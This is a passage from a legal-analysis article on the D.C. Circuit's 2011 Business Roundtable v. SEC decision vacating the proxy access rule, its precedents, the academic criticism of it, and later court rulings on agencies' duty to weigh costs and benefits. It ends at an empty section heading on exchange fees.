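# Business Roundtable v. SEC (2011) and cost-benefit challenges to AI rules

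## The proxy access rule and the SEC's legal duties, to 2010

In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) vacated (legally cancelled) a rule on the election of company directors. The court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had not adequately assessed the rule's economic effects.

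Opponents of rules on artificial intelligence have since invoked the decision. How much it helps them depends on what the SEC's rule did and on the SEC's legal duties at the time, some of which other agencies do not have.

### How shareholders elect directors

Shareholders of a US public company elect its board of directors at an annual meeting, mainly by proxy, using a card that lets them vote without attending. According to Judge Ginsburg's opinion in *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), the sitting directors usually nominate one candidate for each vacancy. The company then sends every shareholder proxy materials, which include the voting card and a statement describing the voting procedures and the nominees' backgrounds.

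A shareholder who prefers a different candidate can start a proxy contest by filing a separate proxy statement and campaigning for votes. Many companies also let shareholders nominate candidates at the meeting, but the SEC (2010) pointed out that the proxy votes are already in by then, so in practice a dissatisfied shareholder had to mail out a rival ballot. The SEC saw a free-rider problem because the shareholder who fights a contest pays for it, while any improvement in the company benefits all shareholders.

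### What Rule 14a-11 changed

Rule 14a-11 would have required companies to list qualifying shareholders' candidates in their proxy materials, on the same card as the board's, a right known as proxy access. The SEC proposed the rule in 2009 and received more than 600 public comments. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law, which gave the SEC explicit authority to make proxy access rules. The SEC adopted the final rule on August 25, 2010.

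To qualify, a shareholder or a group pooling its shares needed at least 3 percent of the company's voting power, held continuously for three years rather than the one year proposed in 2009. The holder also had to keep the shares until the meeting and could not hold them to gain control of the company. Shareholders could use the rule to nominate one candidate or up to 25 percent of the board, whichever was greater, which meant one nominee for a board of three and two for a board of eight. If several groups qualified, the company listed the candidates of the group with the most voting power. Each nominee had to meet the stock exchange's objective standards of independence, and the nominating group could add up to 500 words in support of each.

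The rule covered almost every company that reports to the SEC, including mutual funds and other investment companies, with a three-year delay for the smallest companies. It did not apply if state law or a company's governing documents barred shareholders from nominating directors at all. Commenters had asked the SEC to let each company's board or shareholders decide whether to have proxy access. The SEC refused, reasoning that relying only on such arrangements would be less effective. It did amend another rule, 14a-8, so that shareholders could propose access procedures for their own company, and the petitioners in *Business Roundtable* did not challenge that amendment.

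Three commissioners voted for Rule 14a-11 and two against. The majority concluded that the potential for better-performing boards and higher shareholder value justified the rule's potential costs. One of the dissenters, Kathleen Casey, faulted the majority for failing to act "on the basis of empirical data and sound analysis".

Two business associations, the Business Roundtable and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, petitioned the D.C. Circuit to review the rule on September 29. On October 4, before the rule was due to take effect on November 15, the SEC stayed it until the court decided the case (SEC, *Facilitating Shareholder Director Nominations*, 2010). No shareholder ever nominated a director under the rule.

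### How agencies make rules and courts review them

Most federal rules are made through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which Congress established in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, an agency must publish a notice that cites its legal authority and gives either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the issues. It must then let interested people submit data, views and arguments, and consider them before it issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. These statements are no longer concise, and the SEC's release adopting Rule 14a-11 fills more than a hundred pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The release is that long because an agency has to answer the important comments and because a court will judge the rule on the reasons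 the agency gave at the time, even if its lawyers think of better ones later.

A court must set aside a rule that it finds "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. The standard account of arbitrary and capricious review is the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, which concerned car safety. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it estimated could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It assumed that 60 percent of new cars would get airbags. But by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of cars, and owners could detach most of those belts and leave them detached. The agency therefore repealed the requirement. According to the Supreme Court, the agency thought it unreasonable to impose costs of about $1 billion for a safety benefit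 it could no longer predict.

The Court held the repeal arbitrary. The agency had not discussed the obvious alternative of requiring airbags only. It had also dismissed automatic belts too quickly, overlooking that they keep working until someone detaches them, so drivers who do nothing stay protected.

The opinion set out the test that courts still apply. A rule normally fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem", gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. Review is narrow, and judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. The same test applies whether an agency tightens or loosens regulation.

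*State Farm* also bears on uncertain harms. The Supreme Court accepted that available data often do not settle a regulatory question, and that the agency must then use its judgment to move from facts and probabilities to a policy. An agency may repeal a safety standard because of serious doubts about its effects, if the record supports those doubts and the agency explains them. The test does not require a dollar figure, but the agency must do more than recite "substantial uncertainty".

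### Where duties to weigh costs and benefits come from

Cost-benefit analysis is an agency's estimate of a rule's costs and benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* describes these estimates as monetary when possible and qualitative otherwise. Agencies may have to do the analysis because a president ordered it or because Congress wrote a similar requirement into a statute, a difference that mattered greatly to the SEC in 2010.

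The presidential requirement dates from Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291, which required executive-branch agencies to analyze the benefits and costs of their rules and to issue only those whose benefits outweighed their costs (C. Boyden Gray, *The President's Constitutional Power to Order Cost-Benefit Analysis*, 2017). The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the analyses. By 2010 the governing text was Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which is less strict. It requires an agency to make a reasoned determination that the benefits "justify" the costs, and it recognizes that some of both are hard to quantify.

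That review did not reach the SEC. The SEC is an independent agency, one that Congress set up to work at some distance from the president, and section 3(b) of the order left such agencies out. The exemption had limits. ACUS's *Executive Order 12866* (2018), a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, notes that independent agencies still came under the order's provisions on the regulatory agenda and the annual regulatory plan. But they did not have to send OIRA their rules or their cost-benefit analyses. (A presidential order of February 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), later extended the review to them.)

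The SEC nonetheless wrote cost-benefit analyses. *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by Bruce Kraus, a former SEC lawyer, and Connor Raso, traces the practice to the 1970s. According to the paper, the SEC voluntarily began to include a cost-benefit analysis section in its releases, never sent the section to OIRA, and so exposed it to public comment and eventually to the courts. The executive order, by contrast, exempts analyses written under it from judicial review, and courts seem rarely to have looked at them even when judging other aspects of a rule. An executive agency with a weak analysis had to satisfy the economists at OIRA. The SEC had no such reviewer, and in Kraus and Raso's view this left judges and hostile commenters to decide what a sufficient analysis was.

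Judges can enforce statutes, and several that applied to the SEC touched on economics. Wachter (2025), who headed the SEC's economics division, lists a 1975 provision that bars rules imposing an undue burden on competition, along with the provision at the center of this case, the SEC's economic-effects duty. Congress added this duty to the securities laws through the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. When the SEC makes a rule and has to decide whether the rule is in the public interest, it must consider, besides the protection of investors, "whether the action will promote efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Capital formation is, roughly, raising money for investment.

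The provision uses the verb "consider" and does not require the agency to quantify anything or show that benefits exceed costs. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, emphasized this in a later court brief, arguing that a duty to consider certain factors is narrower than a duty to conduct cost-benefit analysis and leaves an agency wide discretion. *Legislative History of the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996* (2011), a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, took the opposite view, that Congress had cost-benefit analysis in mind when it considered the bill and saw it as part of any inquiry into efficiency or competition.

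Better Markets has the stronger argument on the wording alone, but the history is less clear. Kraus and Raso report that the SEC opposed the provision at the time because it would duplicate the cost-benefit sections the agency was already writing, which suggests that the SEC then thought the two covered much the same ground. Once the provision was law, the SEC added a separate section on it to its releases, but in many proposals that section only invited comment, and the SEC did not define the three terms. The law professor Robert Ahdieh calls the provision "largely forgotten" before the 2011 decision, which is a little overstated, since the SEC had by then lost two cases over it.

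### The earlier defeats: Chamber of Commerce and American Equity

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce brought the earlier case, against a 2004 rule for mutual funds. After enforcement actions exposed trading abuses at a number of funds, the SEC responded by requiring any fund that wanted to make certain otherwise forbidden transactions to have an independent chairman and a board with at least 75 percent independent directors. Judge Ginsburg (2005), in *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, accepted much of the SEC's case. The agency had the authority to set these conditions and could do so as a precaution, although none of the documented abuses had involved the transactions in question. The SEC also did not have to commission a study of whether funds with independent chairmen perform better, because "an agency need not—indeed cannot—base its every action upon empirical data".

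The court found that the SEC had not adequately considered the rule's costs. The SEC had described three ways a fund might meet the 75 percent requirement, but said it could not estimate the cost because it did not know which way funds would choose. Ginsburg wrote that it could at least have given a range. The SEC had also said it had no reliable basis for estimating the cost of any extra staff an independent chairman might want. The court accepted that the SEC might not have been able to estimate a total for the industry, since nobody knew how many funds would hire staff, but said it could readily have estimated the cost to a single fund. Uncertainty did not excuse the SEC from its duty to "determine as best it can the economic implications of the rule". The court also faulted the SEC for ignoring an alternative that its two dissenting commissioners had raised, which was to make each fund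 disclose whether its chairman was independent and let investors choose.

The court returned the rule to the SEC without vacating it. On June 29, 2005, eight days after the ruling, the SEC decided that it had considered the court's points and that the rule needed no modification. The Chamber sued again and won. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates*, the court held that the SEC had not allowed public input and gave the agency 90 days to reconsider.

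The other defeat, *American Equity Investment Life Insurance Company v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2010), concerned fixed indexed annuities. These are insurance contracts that guarantee a minimum payment and add a return tied to a stock index. State insurance law governed them. In January 2009 the SEC adopted Rule 151A, which treated most of them as securities, bringing them under federal disclosure and sales rules. The D.C. Circuit (2010) found this a reasonable reading of the statute but rejected every part of the SEC's discussion of the rule's economic effects.

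The SEC had argued that the rule would increase competition by clarifying an uncertain area of law, which would attract more sellers. The court answered that any rule would provide that clarity, including one that left the annuities entirely to the states. The SEC had also predicted that fuller disclosure would make prices more transparent, but it had not determined how transparent they already were under state law. Its efficiency analysis similarly failed to determine whether existing state protections already let buyers make informed choices. Its claim about capital formation depended on the efficiency claim and failed for the same reason. Without a baseline describing the existing market, the SEC could not tell whether the rule would improve anything, though the court did not ask it to put the benefits in dollars.

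The SEC also argued that the law had not required it to analyze this rule's economic effects. The court refused to consider that argument because the SEC had done the analysis without expressing that reservation. The SEC therefore had to defend the rule on the basis of that analysis.

The court also moved to a harsher remedy in this case. In July 2009 it had returned Rule 151A to the SEC for more work, as it had done with the mutual fund rule. One of the insurers asked for a rehearing, and on July 12, 2010 the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule instead. It weighed how serious the defects were against how much disruption vacating the rule would cause. The SEC said it would probably reissue the rule, but it was still studying state law and could not know what it would find. Since Rule 151A had not yet taken effect, vacating it would disrupt nothing. The SEC later withdrew the rule.

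The SEC adopted Rule 14a-11 a little over six weeks after that order. Two of the three judges who had vacated the annuities rule, David Sentelle and Douglas Ginsburg, also sat on the panel that heard the challenge to the proxy access rule.

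## The 2011 decision and the dispute over its reasoning

The D.C. Circuit vacated Rule 14a-11 on July 22, 2011. Judge Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous panel that the SEC had "failed once again" to assess a rule's economic effects adequately, as it had in the mutual fund and annuities cases. Because the SEC had a duty to consider those effects, adopting the rule without informing itself of them was both arbitrary and capricious and contrary to law.

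The ruling surprised even some people who disliked the rule. *The Bizarre Law and Economics of Business Roundtable v. SEC*, a 2012 critique by Hayden and Bodie, quotes the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who welcomed the result but had publicly called the lawsuit "a long shot". Most academic commentators were critical, though their objections are stronger against some parts of the opinion than others.

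### What it costs to fight a nominee

The SEC accepted that some boards would spend heavily to defeat shareholders' candidates. The Chamber of Commerce had told it that recent proxy contests cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. The SEC replied that directors' fiduciary duty, their legal duty to act in the company's interest, might hold these costs down by stopping them from spending company money on a contest without a good-faith corporate purpose. It added that the ownership requirements might also reduce costs by limiting the number of nominations.

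The court rejected both points. Ginsburg agreed that a board might sensibly decline to fight if the campaign would cost more than the expected harm from losing. But the SEC had no evidence that boards ever held back in this way, so its prediction "had no basis beyond mere speculation". A committee of the American Bar Association had told the SEC that a board would have a duty to oppose a nominee it thought inferior to its own. The ownership requirements were a reason to expect few contests, but they had no bearing on what a company would spend on each one. The SEC had not made its own estimate of that spending or claimed that one was impossible, though figures from past contests were readily available.

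The court applied the phrase "mere speculation" to one prediction about costs, and its complaint about missing numbers concerned campaign spending. It did not fault the SEC for failing to put a dollar value on better boards. *Proxy Access Rule* (Katz, 2011), a Heritage Foundation commentary published four days after the ruling, described the criticisms more broadly. It reported that the court had found much of the SEC's reasoning speculative and had faulted the agency for not quantifying "benefits or costs".

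Hayden and Bodie object that a shareholder's nominee is always someone the board did not choose, so on the bar committee's reasoning boards would have to fight every such nominee. They also point out that the SEC had said only that costs might be limited. Both points are fair, but the SEC still had not estimated the costs. In a footnote, they suggest that the court never endorsed the complaint about the missing estimate. The opinion's text does not support this, since Ginsburg wrote that the SEC "did nothing to estimate and quantify" these costs and had therefore neglected its statutory obligation.

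The SEC had excluded other costs altogether. Contests distract managers and take up time that boards could spend on strategy, but the SEC attributed these costs to shareholders' right under state law to nominate and elect directors. The court called this reasoning "illogical" because it ignored marginal costs, meaning the costs the rule itself would add. If the rule led to ten extra contests, the costs of those ten would count as costs of the rule, whichever law gave shareholders the right to nominate. The SEC had not discounted the rule's benefits in the same way.

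Hayden and Bodie side with the SEC on this, since shareholders could always start contests and companies could always spend money opposing them. Their argument holds for contests that would have happened anyway. They also suggest that the rule might have led to fewer contests, because boards would have listened to unhappy shareholders sooner or put the shareholders' candidates on the board's own slate. This is plausible, but the SEC could not have relied on it without forecasting the total number of contests, which it had not done.

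### How often shareholders would use the rule

In 2009 the SEC estimated that 269 companies a year (208 ordinary reporting companies and 61 investment companies) would receive nominations under the proposed rule. The final release cut the estimate to 51 (45 reporting companies and 6 investment companies). The petitioners challenged the lower estimate, but the court did not think it unreasonable to expect fewer users, since the final rule had stricter eligibility requirements. The court also found no clear conflict between the estimate and the SEC's forecast of 147 proposals a year under Rule 14a-8, which had looser requirements.

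Fisch (2013), in *The Long Road Back*, an article on SEC rulemaking, says the court called the SEC inconsistent for tightening the eligibility requirements. In the opinion, however, the court called the SEC inconsistent about how often the rule would be used. The SEC relied on use being rare when it discussed campaign costs, but when it discussed benefits, it cited comment letters that predicted heavy use, including one that reported a survey of directors in which about 15 percent of listed companies, "hundreds" of them, expected a nomination.

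The size of the problem is easy to see with some arithmetic, which is an illustration and comes from neither the SEC nor the court. Suppose that shareholders nominate candidates at 45 operating companies a year, and that each company spends between $0.8 million and $14 million in response:

- Low estimate: 45 × $0.8 million = $36 million a year
- High estimate: 45 × $14 million = $630 million a year

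An estimate of the benefits from those nominations has to use the same 45 companies as the cost estimate. Otherwise the mismatch can change the result. Suppose each contest costs a company $5 million and brings its shareholders $2 million. If both estimates assume 45 contests, the rule loses $135 million a year. If the benefit estimate assumes 300 contests and the cost estimate assumes 45, the rule appears to gain $375 million a year, although every contest loses money.

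The court also found that the SEC had not addressed how many of the shareholders using the new rule would otherwise have run a traditional proxy contest. Without that "crucial datum", Ginsburg wrote, the SEC could not know whether the rule would produce enough additional contests to be of net benefit. The SEC needed the number because it had relied partly on the value of making contests more practical. Some other benefits don't depend on the number of contests, since a board may behave better merely because a challenge has become easier.

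### The evidence that shareholders would benefit

The court said the SEC had relied "exclusively and heavily" on two studies to predict better boards and higher shareholder value. One was a 2009 study of boards that included some dissident directors, and the other was a 1998 study of proxy contests in general. The SEC itself had said that the 2009 study's long-term findings were hard to interpret and that the evidence as a whole was mixed. Commenters had submitted numerous studies with contrary findings. The court cited one of them, a report in which the economist Elaine Buckberg and the law professor Jonathan Macey said that companies underperformed their peers by 19 to 40 percent in the two years after dissidents won board seats. The court concluded that the SEC had not sufficiently supported its view of the benefits.

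The court's reliance on the Buckberg and Macey report is the weakest part of the opinion. Hayden and Bodie checked the report and found that it was not the new empirical study the court had described. The Business Roundtable had commissioned it, and its 19 to 40 percent figure summarized three older papers on contests held between 1962 and 1988.

Those papers give the rule's opponents less support than the range suggests. Ikenberry and Lakonishok found that shares trailed expectations by 28.6 percent when dissidents won at least one seat and by 41.6 percent when they took control, which Rule 14a-11 did not allow. Borstadt and Zwirlein found a 28 percent shortfall after two years that narrowed to 16 percent after three, but its statistical significance was low because their sample was small. Fleming found a decline of about 14 percent when shareholders elected dissidents and about 25 percent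 when boards appointed them, but warned that removing a few observations could make the decline statistically insignificant. Shareholders also tend to challenge boards at companies already in trouble, so poor results afterwards may reflect the company's earlier condition.

The SEC discounted the contrary studies because later research had questioned them, their authors had admitted limitations, or the SEC itself doubted their methods or scope. The court listed these reasons without examining whether they were sound. Fisch asks where the statute requires that the studies an agency relies on also persuade the judges. The 2005 mutual fund decision had been more permissive. Cox and Baucom note in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* that the court in that case let the SEC rely on its experience, the comments and "limited and conflicting empirical evidence".

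The court also restated the SEC's claim in a stronger form. In the passages that Ginsburg quotes, the SEC said that the rule had "the potential" to improve boards and shareholder value, but the court faulted it for not showing that the rule "will result in" those improvements. Mixed evidence may be enough to support the first claim but not the second. Hayden and Bodie add that the SEC relied mostly on the theory that cheaper nominations make it easier for shareholders to replace bad directors. The court did not explain why that theory, together with mixed evidence, was insufficient, though an agency often has nothing better when its policy is untried.

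### Union and public pension funds

Commenters had warned that union and public pension funds would use the threat of a nomination to win concessions, such as better benefits for unionized workers, that did nothing for other shareholders. The SEC replied that only investors with a large, long-term stake could use the rule, and that disclosure would alert other shareholders to a nominator's narrow interests. The court found this reply inadequate because a company could bear costs even if the nominee lost, either by giving in to the threat or by paying to defeat him, and because one investors' group had told the SEC that union and public pension funds were the institutions "most likely to make use of proxy access". The court held that the SEC had acted arbitrarily by "ducking serious evaluation" of these costs.

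The court offered little evidence of its own that such funds pursue other goals. It quoted a sentence from an article by Leo Strine, a Delaware judge. Hayden and Bodie point out that the sentence had no supporting citation, and that Strine wrote the article in the voice of an imagined "traditionalist" whose views he said were not his own. They also discuss the usual example, a 2004 campaign against directors of the grocery chain Safeway by a union and CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund. Only 17 percent of the shares went against the directors, and the CalPERS chair who had organized the campaign lost his post. They argue that a candidate who served a narrow interest would need other shareholders' votes and would not get them.

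That argument deals with candidates who want to win, but it is less effective against the court's concern about threats. Hayden and Bodie are right, though, that the court named no board that had ever given in to a threat. They also report a study by Ashwini Agrawal that found some evidence of labor motives. Funds affiliated with the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, became more likely to support a company's directors once the federation no longer represented the company's workers. The concern therefore deserved an answer. The SEC's answer was probably not so poor as to be arbitrary, since the court conceded that the agency "did not completely ignore" the costs.

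### Mutual funds

Because the court found the rule invalid in general, it was also invalid for mutual funds and other investment companies. The court discussed them anyway, in case the SEC later tried to apply "a newly justified version of the rule" to them. Federal law already gave fund shareholders special protections, including a vote on the contract with the fund's manager, and the SEC had barely explained why proxy access would help them as much as it would help other shareholders.

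The rule could also cost funds more. One manager typically runs a whole family of funds, and in a survey 81 percent of these families had a single board for all their funds. If shareholders of one fund elected their own nominee to its board, that director could force separate meetings. The SEC responded that this would happen only if shareholders elected such a nominee. Ginsburg called that an "unutterably mindless" reason for applying the rule to funds, because it defended the rule by saying it would cost nothing if nobody used it successfully. The phrase became one of the opinion's best-known lines, but it referred only to this argument.

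The court did not decide whether the SEC should have let each company's shareholders choose their own system or whether the rule violated the First Amendment. It vacated the rule without discussing how disruptive that would be, although it had discussed this in the annuities case.

### Whether the law required so much analysis

Cox and Baucom object that the court applied a standard Congress had not enacted, and they expressly leave aside its findings about the evidence. Like Better Markets, they stress that the 1996 statute says only "consider", and they add evidence from its drafting. The Senate had passed a version requiring the SEC's chief economist to report on the likely economic effects of each proposed rule, but the final law used the House's looser wording. Congress showed it could be explicit when it later told another financial regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission,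 to "consider the costs and benefits" of its actions.

They also trace the court's standard to *Public Citizen*, a 2004 case about truck drivers' working hours. The 2011 opinion faulted the SEC for not making "tough choices" between competing estimates or hazarding a guess. That language originated in *Public Citizen*, and the mutual fund decision later applied it to the SEC. The statute in *Public Citizen* expressly required the agency to consider costs and benefits, and even there the passage was not necessary to the result.

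Cox and Baucom acknowledge that the history is not entirely one-sided. In its report on the 1996 law, the House committee said it expected "rigorous analysis", with specific analysis of costs and benefits "whenever practicable". Kraus and Raso find that courts were already moving toward requiring economic findings before Congress passed the statutes that later challengers relied on.

The dispute is also narrower because the SEC itself had concluded that the rule's benefits justified its costs. A court could hold it to that analysis, as in the annuities case. Cox and Baucom concede that the SEC would have been better protected if it had not based its case on a cost-benefit conclusion. Judged against the SEC's own analysis, two of the court's criticisms hold up well: the SEC assumed different levels of use when estimating costs and benefits, and it left out costs that the rule itself would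 cause. The criticism that it had not estimated campaign spending depends more on the court's reading of the statute.

Fisch thinks Rule 14a-11 was a bad rule, but she makes a different objection to the decision. She argues that the court substituted its own policy judgment for Congress's, since the Dodd-Frank Act had authorized proxy access a month before the SEC acted. But the Act provided that the SEC "may" issue such rules, on terms it found to be in shareholders' interests. That settled the SEC's power to act, but the SEC still had to justify the terms it chose. The court's reference to a newly justified rule also suggests that it did not think it had ruled out proxy access.

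A 2012 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, which Hayden and Bodie quote, went further and concluded that the court's standard "all but bars contested reforms". That is an exaggeration for most of the faults the court found. The SEC could have used one forecast of contests throughout and given a range for campaign spending from figures it already had. The criticism is much stronger for the court's treatment of the benefits, because the court did not indicate how much evidence would have been enough. Fisch found that the D.C. Circuit had not upheld a single challenged SEC rule in the securities cases she reviewed, so the agency had no example of an adequate analysis to copy. By contrast, a study of appeals court decisions from 1996 to 2006 found that courts upheld 64 percent of the challenged decisions of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Labor Relations Board. Fisch suggests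 that judges may defer less on financial regulation because they doubt that it involves real technical expertise.

The main academic defense of *Business Roundtable* is Masur and Posner's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018), which calls the case and a decision that struck down a federal asbestos rule the two "most vilified" in administrative law. Masur and Posner argue that the courts "acted properly" in both, because the agencies' analyses were seriously defective and because courts should require agencies to show that their rules pass an adequate cost-benefit analysis. The *Business Roundtable* opinion fits the first reason better than the second. The court required the SEC to determine the rule's economic implications "as best it can" and tied this to a duty it called "unique" to the SEC. It did not announce a cost-benefit test for every agency.

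Some early readers nevertheless expected the decision to reach well beyond the SEC. *The Political Economy of Financial Rulemaking After Business Roundtable*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, predicted that if the D.C. Circuit kept to its reasoning, federal agencies could no longer rely on pro forma cost-benefit analyses. The SEC changed its own practice quickly. In March 2012 it issued new staff guidance, and its chairman, Mary Schapiro, told Congress that economists would be more involved in writing rules and that releases would quantify more of the costs and benefits.

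### Share prices and forecasts of use

Economists tried to judge proxy access by how investors reacted to news about it. If investors expect a rule to improve how companies are run, share prices should rise when the rule becomes more likely and fall when it becomes less likely, especially at the companies it would affect most. According to Hayden and Bodie, a study by Bo Becker and colleagues found that the companies most exposed to the proxy access rule lost value when the SEC announced a stay of the rule in October 2010. This suggests that investors had expected the rule to help.

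Two other studies, by Ali Akyol and colleagues and by David Larcker and colleagues, found that markets reacted negatively to the SEC's proposal. Fisch had criticized both in an earlier article because of how they coded events and because other news could have moved prices at the same time. Hayden and Bodie also question why the market's reaction on a particular day should get special weight. Neither the SEC nor the court discussed these studies. The conflicting findings fit the SEC's description of the evidence as mixed and give little support to the petitioners' confidence that the rule would harm companies.

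Commentators agreed more about how often shareholders would have used the rule. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argued in 2011 that proxy access was unlikely to be important in any form, and Fisch called the rule "largely ineffective", since few investors had held 3 percent of a company for three years. Their forecasts are much closer to the SEC's estimate of 51 companies a year than to the "hundreds" in the comment letter. If they were right, both sides had overstated the rule's effects, and its costs to companies as a whole and benefits to shareholders would have been equally modest. Shareholders could still propose proxy access at individual companies under the amended Rule 14a-8.

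## What later courts have required when benefits cannot be measured, 2012–2026

On March 16, 2012, the SEC's lawyers and economists emailed new guidance to the agency's rule writers to improve economic analysis and help the SEC's rules survive in court. According to a 2013 report by the SEC's inspector general, the guidance requires each release to explain why the rule is needed, describe what would happen without it, discuss reasonable alternatives, and analyze the likely consequences of the rule and the main alternatives. It also requires economists to join the work before the agency settles on an approach.

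Under SEC guidance, staff must quantify benefits and costs "to the extent possible" and discuss how uncertain the estimates are. If they cannot quantify an effect, they must describe it in words and explain why they could not quantify it. This requirement addresses one of the faults the court found in 2011, when the SEC had neither estimated companies' campaign spending nor explained why it could not. The chairman has directed staff to follow the guidance, but outsiders cannot enforce it. The SEC's *Economic Analysis* page states that the guidance creates no legal rights.

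The SEC's inspector general hired a consulting firm to check 12 rules that the agency proposed or adopted between March and November 2012. All 12 releases justified the rule and discussed alternatives, but 10 described the baseline incompletely. Only one quantified any benefit, and the SEC did not always explain why it had left effects unquantified. Ellig (2016), in *Improvements in SEC Economic Analysis since Business Roundtable*, found that the SEC's analysis improved substantially after the guidance, including on quantification. But most of the benefits in the 2012 rules were unquantified, and agencies needed to know whether courts would accept that.

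### Data to prevent financial crises

The D.C. Circuit accepted an unquantified benefit in 2013. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, had narrowed an exemption from registration for mutual funds and similar companies. Funds that traded more than a limited amount of derivatives for purposes other than hedging now had to register, and the CFTC added new reporting requirements. The agency explained that nobody had reliable information about how these funds used derivatives, and that the data would help regulators find risks to the financial system. It did not estimate what the data would be worth in preventing a future crisis.

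In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013), the Chamber of Commerce and a mutual fund association challenged a CFTC rule. The D.C. Circuit upheld it, even though the CFTC's statute, unlike the SEC's, expressly mentions costs and benefits and lists five factors for evaluating them. Judge Sentelle, who had sat on the *Business Roundtable* panel, wrote that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". The CFTC had met its duty by discussing the benefit in words. Sentelle added that when Congress wants "rigorous, quantitative economic analysis", it makes that clear in the agency's statute.

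The challengers relied on *Business Roundtable*, but the court distinguished it. The CFTC had examined how the SEC already regulated these funds and explained which gaps its own rule would fill. In *Business Roundtable*, the SEC had barely considered the protections that fund shareholders already had. The challengers also argued that the CFTC should have gathered more market data first. Sentelle called this demand a "catch-22" because the rule was a way of gathering data.

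The decision gives an agency less freedom than its best-known phrase suggests. The unmeasured benefit in the case was helping to prevent rare events, and the opinion mentions no method the challengers had proposed for valuing it.

### The share-buyback rule

Ten years later the SEC lost a case in which commenters had proposed methods for quantifying a rule's effects. In May 2023 it adopted a rule requiring companies to explain why they bought back their own shares and to report each day's purchases once a quarter. A company may buy its shares because it thinks they are cheap, but executives can also use a buyback to raise earnings per share and so increase their bonuses. The SEC wanted investors to be able to tell these motives apart. It said it could not quantify many of the rule's effects, and it described them in words.

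The Chamber of Commerce and two Texas business groups argued that *Business Roundtable* required the SEC to quantify whenever feasible. The Fifth Circuit rejected that reading in *Chamber of Com of the USA v. SEC* (2023). Judge Jerry Smith wrote that a duty to "consider" efficiency, competition and capital formation leaves the choice of method to the agency. In his account, the SEC lost in 2011 because its prediction was speculation, which he considered equivalent to no economic analysis.

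The SEC still lost, partly because of how it had defended its choice. It had asked commenters for data that would help it quantify the rule's effects, and the business groups had made three suggestions:

- use academic databases to find how much executive pay depended on earnings per share, and whether that went along with buybacks
- repeat a British study of how often buybacks had triggered bonuses that executives would otherwise have missed
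- compare share prices and trading conditions in countries where companies disclosed buybacks more often

The SEC admitted that it had considered none of the suggestions. Its only reason for relying on a qualitative analysis was that it could not quantify the effects, so it had to use the suggested data or explain why they would not help. Its lawyers first discussed the suggestions at oral argument, which was too late.

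Smith overstated what the data could have shown. Counting the companies that tie bonuses to earnings per share would show how many executives have a motive to misuse buybacks, but not how much investors gain from reading a company's reasons for a buyback. The foreign comparisons come closer to measuring that gain. The SEC could have pointed out the data's limits in its release.

The court also found that the SEC had not substantiated the rule's benefits. The agency conceded that it had never shown improper buybacks to be a problem in practice, but argued that the possibility of them left investors uncertain and that disclosure would reduce this uncertainty. Smith replied that reasonable investors worry about a risk according to its likelihood and severity, so the SEC had to show that improper buybacks were "a genuine problem". He also found that the SEC contradicted itself by treating the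 disclosures as valuable new information when it discussed benefits, while assuming in its discussion of costs that they would reveal little of value to competitors.

When a harm is uncertain, the "genuine problem" requirement is harder to meet than the requirement to answer comments. Any agency can answer comments, but one that cannot measure how often a harm occurs may struggle to prove that the harm is serious. The court did not say how much evidence would be enough, but in the same opinion it held that the harm was real enough for the SEC to compel companies to speak without violating the First Amendment.

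The court gave the SEC 30 days to correct the defects. After 22 days the agency asked for an extension with no end date, which the court refused. The SEC then reported that it had been unable to finish, and on December 19 the court vacated the rule in a second opinion, *Chamber of Com. of the U.S. v. SEC* (2023). The deadline had left no time for public comment on new estimates, since Smith's first opinion had noted that the public generally gets at least 30 days to comment on a proposal. The SEC had already lost the second mutual fund case for skipping public comment.

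### Two rules adopted at one meeting

The Fifth Circuit used stronger language about numbers in 2025, though in a narrower case. The SEC had adopted two rules on October 13, 2023. One required lenders of securities, or their intermediaries, to report each loan by the end of the day. The other required large investment managers to report their short sales monthly so that the SEC could publish aggregate figures. The rules are related because short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and most share lending serves short selling.

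The SEC took the lending rule into account when it analyzed the short-sale rule, but it analyzed the lending rule without considering the short-sale rule because, it said, the short-sale rule was still only a proposal when the commissioners adopted the lending rule. They adopted the short-sale rule about 75 minutes later. In the Fifth Circuit's *Natl Assoc Priv Fund Mgr v. SEC* (2025), Judge Cory Wilson called the SEC's approach "a short-cutting fiction" and held that the agency should have considered the rules' combined effects. He rejected the other challenges and returned both rules to the SEC without vacating them.

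The court told the SEC to "consider and quantify" the cumulative impact, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 ruling that the SEC has no general duty to quantify. Judge Wilson cited the 2023 decision on other points but did not discuss that part of it. Nearly all of his reasoning concerns the SEC's failure to consider the rules' combined effects, and he stressed that the holding applied only to rules developed and adopted together. One Fifth Circuit panel normally cannot overrule another, so "quantify" is best read as an instruction about these two rules.

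### The cap on exchange fees

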